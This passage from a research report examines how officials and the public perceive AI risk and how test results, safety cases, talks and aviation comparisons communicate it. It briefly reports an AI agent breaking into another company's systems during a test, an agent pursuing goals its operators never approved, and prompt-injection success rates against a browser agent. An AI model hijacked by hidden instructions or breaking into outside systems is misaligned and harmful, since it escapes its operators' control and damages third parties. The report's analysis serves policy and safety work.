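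Five of the ten people who answered a follow-up survey felt confident applying the rules with the tool alone. In the larger group, 21 of 67 had trouble with particular questions. The researchers did not check the larger group's answers against a lawyer's, so the study can't show how often companies classify systems wrongly. Its data also come from one company and predate the Commission's February 2025 guidance on the definition of AI.

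That definition matters because it leaves out software that only follows fixed rules. Australia's Robodebt scheme would probably have fallen outside the Act altogether.

### After a vivid event

ChatGPT's release drew legislators' attention to a real weakness in their draft, but a striking event can also draw attention to the wrong place. Environmental law has examples of both. In 1948, smoke from a zinc works in Donora, Pennsylvania, killed more than 20 people and helped make air pollution a national concern. Air pollution was a serious danger that deserved the attention.

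In polls reported by EPA Journal, the share of Americans who called accidental oil spills "very serious" rose from 38% in 1988 to 60% in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The EPA's science advisers ranked spills among the lower ecological risks. The accident probably did not cause the whole rise, since concern about many environmental problems grew in those years. The share who were very worried about the greenhouse effect rose by 15 points and the share very worried about ozone depletion by 13, and the advisers rated both as high risks.

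People who remember a disaster easily may overrate its probability, as research on the availability heuristic would predict. But an incident is also evidence, and an official who ignored it would be making a mistake too. How far it should change her mind depends on how surprising it would be if the danger were small. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Agents breaking into outside systems | Tankers spilling oil |
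|---|---|---|
| Her estimate that the danger is serious, before the incident | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of an incident by now if the danger is serious | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of an incident by now if it is minor | 10% | 80% |
| Her estimate after the incident | 50% | 11% |

She gets the last row by comparing two products. For the agents, 10% × 90% and 90% × 10% are both 9%, so after the incident a serious danger is as likely as a minor one. For the tankers, the products are 9% and 72%, so the probability of the serious case is only one in nine. People already knew that tankers sometimes run aground, so one more accident taught them little about how often it happens. Ten news stories about the same accident would teach them nothing more.

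In July 2026, OpenAI published its account of an agent that had broken into another company's systems during a test. An official who had thought this impossible should have changed her mind, but to estimate how often it would happen, she would also need to know how many similar tests had ended without a break-in and whether the agents her country's companies use have the same access. She might still act before she had those figures if the remedy imposed little burden, such as requiring companies to report break-ins, which would also supply the missing evidence.

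How officials classify the event could matter as much as how alarmed they are. If they treat it as a security matter, they will draw more attention to the risk that federal documents already mention most. If they see an agent pursuing a goal that its operators never approved, they will draw attention to a subject that only 38 of the 684 documents mention. Hung and colleagues' count stops six months before OpenAI's account, so repeating the count would show which of the two subjects is now mentioned more often than before.

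### Jurisdiction, lobbying and tractability

Officials' attention can fail to match risk because the law limits where they can act, even if their intuitions are sound. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributed this mismatch at the EPA partly to the dozen or so laws the agency enforced, each with its own standards, which left it little freedom to move effort from one problem to another. The agency also had no clear authority over indoor air pollution.

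Jurisdiction could also explain why so many federal AI documents concern public administration and national security. The federal government can instruct its own departments much more easily than it can regulate a private hospital. Adding general banking and health laws to the archive could test this. If the gaps for finance and health care then closed, that would show that officials had not neglected those sectors.

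Lobbying is harder to detect, because a campaign that stops a proposal before anyone writes it down leaves no document to count. The EPA's history shows that industry can influence what regulators manage to do. Driesen describes how companies resisted supplying data on the health effects of chemicals, and how a court overturned the agency's ban on asbestos, one of the best-documented dangers in environmental law. AI companies have obvious reasons to oppose rules that would limit their power, but the two mappings contain no evidence on whether lobbying kept power centralisation out of federal documents, though records of meetings and drafts might.

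Tractability, meaning how easily someone can do something about a problem, fits the pattern of topics better. Officials have long experience of writing rules on security and privacy. To write a rule on power centralisation, they would first have to settle a political argument about who should hold power. To write one on interactions between AI agents, they would have to decide who is responsible when two companies' agents cause harm together. The Delphi panel's estimates partly support this explanation. The risks that the panel thought cheap safeguards would reduce least included power centralisation, environmental harm and inequality, which federal documents rarely mention, but also dangerous capabilities and weapons, which the documents discuss much more often.

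A problem that is hard to solve may still deserve attention, since nobody will find a remedy without looking for one. Morgenstern noticed that long-established EPA programmes collected data they could use to justify more spending, while a programme for a new problem had no data and struggled to make its case. Multi-agent risks may also lack the data needed to justify spending. For such a risk, a regulator could first spend a small sum on measurement, then use the results to decide how much more to spend.

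## How can AI risk be explained to non-experts?

Officials, buyers and executives usually learn about an AI system's risk from material someone else has prepared, such as a test summary, a one-page card, a talk or a comparison with flying. Any of these can mislead them even if every figure is correct.

A good explanation of risk gives people more accurate beliefs and helps them make better choices. Neither more alarm nor more trust shows that an explanation worked, since a briefing that made every AI product seem dangerous would also turn people against the safe ones. Trippenbach and colleagues instead want concern about everyday harms to create "policy demand" for regulation. A campaign can reasonably judge its messages by whether they create that demand, but a hospital choosing between two programs needs to know which one fails more often.

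One way to test an explanation is to brief people on two products, one of which did much worse in tests. A good briefing makes them more worried about the worse product and less worried about the better one. If their worry rises equally for both, the briefing hasn't helped them choose. Researchers have seldom measured this. They have more often counted clicks, as in the email experiment with state legislators, or asked people whether they felt they understood, which people can be wrong about.

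### Words, percentages and frequencies

Reports often describe risks in phrases such as "very likely", which readers interpret differently from the people who wrote them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments, defines its phrases numerically, with "very likely" meaning a chance above 90% and "unlikely" one below 33%. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues reported an experiment in which 223 people read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and put a number on each phrase. Their numbers were often far from the panel's definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them.

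Budescu's team repeated the study in 24 countries and 17 languages and published the results in 2014. People consistently read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" as less certain and "very unlikely" as more probable. Their answers came closer to the official meaning when the researchers printed the numerical range beside each phrase. The participants were members of the public, and officials may have more practice with such phrases. But a specialist who writes that an AI disaster is "very unlikely", meaning 1%, still leaves an official to guess the number.

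Numbers can mislead too. The table gives three forms of one result from Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude in the Chrome browser.

| Form | The same result |
|---|---|
| Words | With the new safeguards, hidden instructions are unlikely to hijack the agent. |
| Relative change | The new safeguards cut successful attacks by 53%. |
| Frequencies | Of every 1,000 attacks, 236 succeeded without the new safeguards and 112 succeeded with them. |

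On the climate panel's scale, "unlikely" describes the agent both with and without the safeguards, since both rates are below 33%. The relative reduction would still be 53% if the rate had fallen from 0.236% to 0.112%, even though both rates would be about 100 times lower than the actual ones. Only the frequencies show both how much the safeguards helped and how much risk remains.

Even the frequencies leave out how often agents encounter attacks, because they are measured per attack and not per day of use. Suppose an agency's agents read 10,000 web pages a day and one page in 10,000 contains an attack. With the safeguards, an attack would succeed about once every nine days. If one page in a million contained an attack, one would succeed about once every two and a half years.

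Frequencies help most when the danger is rare. The school weapons detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless bags. Suppose that it never misses a gun and that 1 bag in 10,000 contains one. Of every 10,000 bags, one contains a gun and sets off the alarm, and about ten harmless bags also set it off, so only about one alarm in 11 is real. Without these counts, many people asked how likely an alarm is to mean a gun would think of the detector's 99.9% success rate on harmless bags.

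Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. The doctors got 10% of the problems right when the information came as probabilities and 46% when it came as counts of patients. Doctors make decisions with such figures, so this study is more relevant to decision makers than most studies of number formats. People who are less comfortable with numbers also understand risks better as frequencies and absolute rates, according to research cited in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025).

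### What officials do with a result

The best evidence on how officials respond to figures comes from an experiment in *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), conducted in November 2025 on 1,713 employees of American cities and counties. The employees compared pairs of invented programmes for reducing evictions, youth crime or staff burnout and said which, if either, they would recommend. Each programme came with a table of up to 15 facts, which the researchers varied at random.

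The size of a programme's effect mattered most. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. They were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the effect appeared as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or standard deviations. In the housing scenario, for example, 6% of families faced eviction and the standard deviation between cities was 3 points, so the same fall could be described as half a standard deviation, 1.5 points or 25%. Officials preferred the version that sounded largest. A supplier that advertises "53% fewer attacks" probably benefits in the same way.

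Officials paid little attention to the quality of the evidence. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme tested in a randomised experiment than one assessed by a focus group, a gap that could be due to chance. Increasing the sample from 20 to 5,000 people added 3.2 points. They also considered studies with large effects more trustworthy, even though the studies were otherwise identical. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect.

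If officials treat AI products the same way, they could give a supplier's claim of 99% accuracy on 20 hand-picked cases nearly as much weight as an independent test of thousands. A footnote about the sample probably would not help. Stating the result as a range might help more, for example "between 43 and 82 of every 100 cases missed" instead of "67% missed, based on a small pilot". Nobody has tested this with AI products.

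Only 0.7% of the officials invited took part, and they were more educated and more often Democrats than local government employees in general. Most were front-line staff or lower-level managers, and only 2.5% held elected office. The researchers found no meaningful differences by role, but some groups were too small to reveal them.

### Helping officials respond to size

People can care about the size of an effect without responding to it in proportion. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, surveyed 191 US federal employees, mostly in senior grades, whose work involved evidence about government programmes. Each read about six invented programmes and chose the most their department should pay for each one, from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

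The researchers measured a programme's impact by the number of years of benefit that it produced across everyone it helped. For example, a programme might reach a million people and persuade 10% of them to take a first step, such as clicking on an advertisement for a health group. If 1 in 100 of those people then gained a lasting benefit that they would not have had otherwise, and it lasted a year, the impact would be:

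*1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 year = 1,000 person-years*

Toma and Bell studied how officials valued randomly chosen versions of the same programme, which had 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much impact as the weakest version. They estimated that officials' valuations rose by 0.33% for each 1% increase in impact (an elasticity of 0.33). The valuations would have risen by 1% if officials had valued programmes in proportion to their impact.

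Two aids made the amounts officials would pay more proportional to a programme's impact. One showed two versions of a programme side by side. The other was a calculator that converted each possible cost into a yearly cost per person helped, using only information officials already had. The table shows how much more officials would pay for ten times the impact, calculated from the estimated elasticities.

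| How officials saw the programmes | Extra value placed on ten times the impact |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.1 times as much |
| With the cost calculator | 3.4 times as much |
| Two versions side by side | 3.9 times as much |
| In exact proportion to impact | 10 times as much |

The aids changed officials' answers without adding any facts, so the original answers probably did not reflect only what officials wanted. Officials who felt surer of their answers also responded more to impact, which suggests that some of the others found the sums difficult. An official may still have good reasons not to value programmes in exact proportion to their impact. For example, a new programme may have some political value however many people it helps.

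The officials responded especially weakly to the number of people a programme reached. They valued a programme about 1.7 times as much when it reached ten times as many people, but about 3.8 times as much when its benefits lasted ten times as long. Reach corresponds to exposure in AI risk, so officials may also respond weakly when told how many people an AI system exposes to harm.

According to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, both aids worked by lowering the value officials placed on weak programmes, but officials went back to their old habits on later decisions without an aid. An agency would therefore have to build the aid into its forms instead of teaching it once in a workshop. Only 13% of the officials invited completed the survey. They were judging benefits, so it is an inference that the aids would work for risks.

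The side-by-side versions differed in only one respect, but two AI products usually differ in many. A calculator for AI risk would also need a figure for the severity of each mistake. Because that figure is partly a value judgement, the calculator should let officials change it and see whether their ranking of the products changes.

### Cards and atlases

Some researchers have designed formats specifically for AI. The Impact Assessment Card puts a system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards, data and accuracy on one page, with a colour-coded bar for its risk level under the EU's AI Act. In a study of 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public, Bogucka and colleagues compared the card with a full report containing similar information.

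Each person read the card for one system and the report for the other. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates in a car park. Participants then wrote an email for or against the system, and two of the researchers scored the email from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had read.

| Group | Email score: report | Email score: card | Average time: report | Average time: card |
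|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The compliance experts are closest to decision makers, since people in their jobs advise companies on whether to approve a system. They did better in less time. But emails were graded on whether they made a clear recommendation and gave varied, specific arguments, so an email could earn full marks whether it supported or opposed the system. The trial therefore shows that the card helps people argue about a system, but not whether they judged its risk more accurately. Some participants, including developers, also worried that the card left out information they needed.

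The coloured bar also calls for caution because earlier research found that red raises perceived risk. The AI Act's risk levels don't account for failure rates, so two checkouts with very different error rates would get the same colour.

Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) built the *Atlas of AI Risks*, an interactive map of 138 uses of facial recognition, from unlocking phones to tracking people in public. The map lists risks, benefits and possible safeguards for each use. Before building it, they asked 40 people to write to regulators about facial recognition, and together these people came up with only 22 uses. An atlas could therefore remind people of uses they would otherwise overlook.

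In the trial, 140 Americans used either the Atlas or a dashboard modelled on a view of the AI Incident Database. Of those who used the Atlas, 53% agreed that it helped them understand both risks and benefits, against 32% for the dashboard. They also rated the Atlas easier to use, giving it 68 out of 100 against 50 for the dashboard. These are opinions about the tools, and the trial did not check what people had learned. Atlas users also spent longer exploring, which the researchers counted as a success, but for the card they counted less time as a success, so time is a poor measure of whether an explanation worked.

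A language model wrote most of the Atlas, and people with experience in responsible AI then checked it. They accepted 93% of the risks and 82% of the benefits but agreed only weakly with each other about which items were right, so a polished map can make these risks and benefits look more settled than they are.

### Explaining confidence to executives

Executives who decide whether to release an advanced model may receive a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain why confidence in such an argument is easy to overestimate. If a claim requires several independent steps to all be true, its probability is the product of theirs. In one of their illustrations, seven steps with probabilities between 60% and 90% support a claim with a probability of only 17%. To be 95%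 sure of a claim with seven such steps, an evaluator would need to be 99.3% sure of each one. An argument with several independent lines of support would be less fragile.

For executives without a technical background, Barrett and colleagues recommend a one-page chart showing the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the level of confidence. They also suggest a written statement in which the evaluator explains the judgement, describes the doubts they explored and identifies evidence that could disprove the case. The advice draws on research in other fields, and its format has less evidence behind it than the Impact Assessment Card, which has been tested in a trial.

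Barrett and colleagues recommend saying that harm will happen 10% of the time rather than that it won't happen 90% of the time, because the positive version may encourage people to take risks. This recommendation conflicts with the aim of giving people accurate beliefs. The worry about encouraging risk justifies the negative version only if executives already take too many risks. An evaluator who doesn't know whether they do can give both figures, for example "10 of every 100 deployments would cause this harm and 90 would not".

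### A talk at Harvard

Talks and debates reach people who would not read a safety case. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then had a conversation of about 35 minutes with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

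In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members, before and after the event, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They matched both answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most of the change came from people who had heard less about the subject.

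| Prior familiarity | People | Average change in estimate | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 points | 0% | 20% |

People who knew little about the subject before the event were therefore the most likely to change their minds. But there was no control group, so the survey can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. People who had just listened to the speaker may have felt pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and some may have answered differently because they had thought about the question for an hour. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave, the measured average rise is too large.

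The audience was also unusual, because people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title and their median answer beforehand was already between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%, though their question did not include the assumption that companies faced few obstacles. The Harvard survey did not record whether attendees made decisions about AI, so the result may not apply to officials.

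Kestin and Soares describe the changes as belief updates, partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Confidence rose most among those who had known little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Nobody knows the true probability, so we can't tell whether their new estimates were more accurate and deserved more confidence. Specialists disagree widely about the probability, so an hour with one speaker is a weak reason to become much more confident.

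Organisers could improve the design by randomly assigning half of the audience to answer before the event and half afterwards. Comparing the halves would remove the effect of answering twice, although people might still feel pressure to agree. A follow-up months later, after the audience had heard from a sceptic, would show how much of the change in their answers lasted.

### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

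Comparisons with familiar dangers spread easily because they require no background knowledge. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (January 2026), Noetel reported that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He contrasted this with forecasts of AI catastrophe, which he put at no less than 4,000 times the risk of flying, and asked readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day.

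For aviation, Noetel gives a risk of death of 1 in 30 million per flight and about 150 deaths a year. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, or about five full airliners a day. For AI, he cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 but does not show how they lead to the multiplier of 4,000.

Readers can reconstruct the calculation from the median forecasts of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which counted the death of over 10% of humanity as a catastrophe. Suppose extinction would kill 8 billion people and any lesser catastrophe 800 million.

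| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.4% | 3% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 32 million | 240 million |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe | 1.7% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from a lesser catastrophe | 14 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year, over 75 years | about 610,000 | about 4.2 million |
| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths | about 4,000 | about 28,000 |

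The results are close to Noetel's 4,000 and to the 30,000 he gives for AI experts, so he probably made a similar calculation. This is a reasonable way to estimate expected deaths, but the comparison hides several things a decision maker would want to know.

Deaths from plane crashes are already happening and can be counted, whereas Noetel's image of five crashes a day takes the deaths from a possible future AI disaster and spreads them evenly over 75 years. The superforecasters' estimates imply about a 98% chance that no such disaster will happen by 2100 and a 2% chance that at least 800 million people will die. The image is therefore too alarming about the present. It may also make the danger seem easier to correct than it would be, because people could watch and respond to a steady toll of crashes, but a single disaster might give them no chance to learn from it.

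The multiple also depends on how often a person flies. An expected 610,000 deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 13,000 for the average person. Someone who takes 100 flights a year has a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying in a crash, so for that person the AI risk is about 23 times as high as the risk of flying. The figure of 4,000 uses the same forecasts, but is so large partly because the average person rarely flies.

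Different forecasts change the multiple too. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Counting only the minimum of 800 million deaths, the multiple would be about 1,400 in the slow case and 7,100 in the rapid one. A single headline number hides this fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress, and governments and companies can influence how fast AI develops.

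Finally, the public's expectation was about AI systems in general, and many respondents may have been thinking of the products they use. The forecasts cover what AI as a whole, including systems nobody has built yet, might do by 2100. The multiple therefore can't be used to decide whether a hospital's scan reader is safe. It would be fairer to compare the scan reader with the doctors it assists, on the same patients.

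A looser comparison avoids some of these problems. According to UQ News (2026), Neil Thompson, director of the research group MIT FutureTech, said that the nuclear power or aviation industries would consider risks as high as the Delphi panel's estimates "intolerable". He compared how much risk each industry accepts, without giving a numerical ratio. But readers still need to know that the panel's definition of a catastrophe did not require any deaths.

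### A briefing on one system

The evidence supports a short, five-item briefing. The example uses the University of Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis program, with the published counts converted to frequencies.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff, who decide what to do. |
| Exposure | All the patients it monitors, which was 38,455 hospital stays in the test. |
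| Test results | Of every 1,000 stays, 66 involved sepsis. The program flagged 22 of these and missed 44. It also raised alerts in 159 stays without sepsis. |
| Uncertainty | One hospital tested one version. Epic defined sepsis differently and reported better results. |
| What would change the assessment | A test of the newer version on this hospital's own patients. |

The description of use comes first because both a model's risk and people's opinions of it depend on what it is used for. It should also cover what the buyer must provide, in this case staff to check 181 alerts per 1,000 stays. Spohn and colleagues found that officials were 5.4 points more likely to recommend a programme that fitted existing processes than one that didn't. Yet only about 30% of the nearly 16,000 research documents they examined gave any information about costs.

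Exposure, the number of people affected, needs its own line because the officials in Toma and Bell's study responded weakly to it. Where possible, the briefing should show a second product beside the first, with the same five items, since side-by-side presentation helped those officials most.

Test results should be given as counts of people or uses rather than as probabilities, a choice supported by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's study of doctors. The counts should include both missed cases and false alarms. Studies by Budescu's team support avoiding phrases such as "performs well". A relative improvement should appear only beside the two rates it compares.

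An explanation should state uncertainty next to the result, because the local officials mostly ignored how a study was done. It should also say whether the uncertainty comes from the measurement or from applying the result in a different setting. A larger test would narrow a wide uncertainty range, but it would not show whether a result from Michigan holds in a small rural hospital.

The last item has the least direct evidence behind it because it adapts the evaluator's statement that Barrett and colleagues recommend. It is useful because AI products change while keeping their names. A reader who knows which new test or update would overturn the assessment can tell when it is out of date.

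Nobody has tested the five items together. A researcher could choose two products with very different test results, then give half of a group of procurement officers this briefing on them and the other half the suppliers' own descriptions. The briefing works if more of its readers than of the other group choose the safer product and can say roughly how often each one fails.
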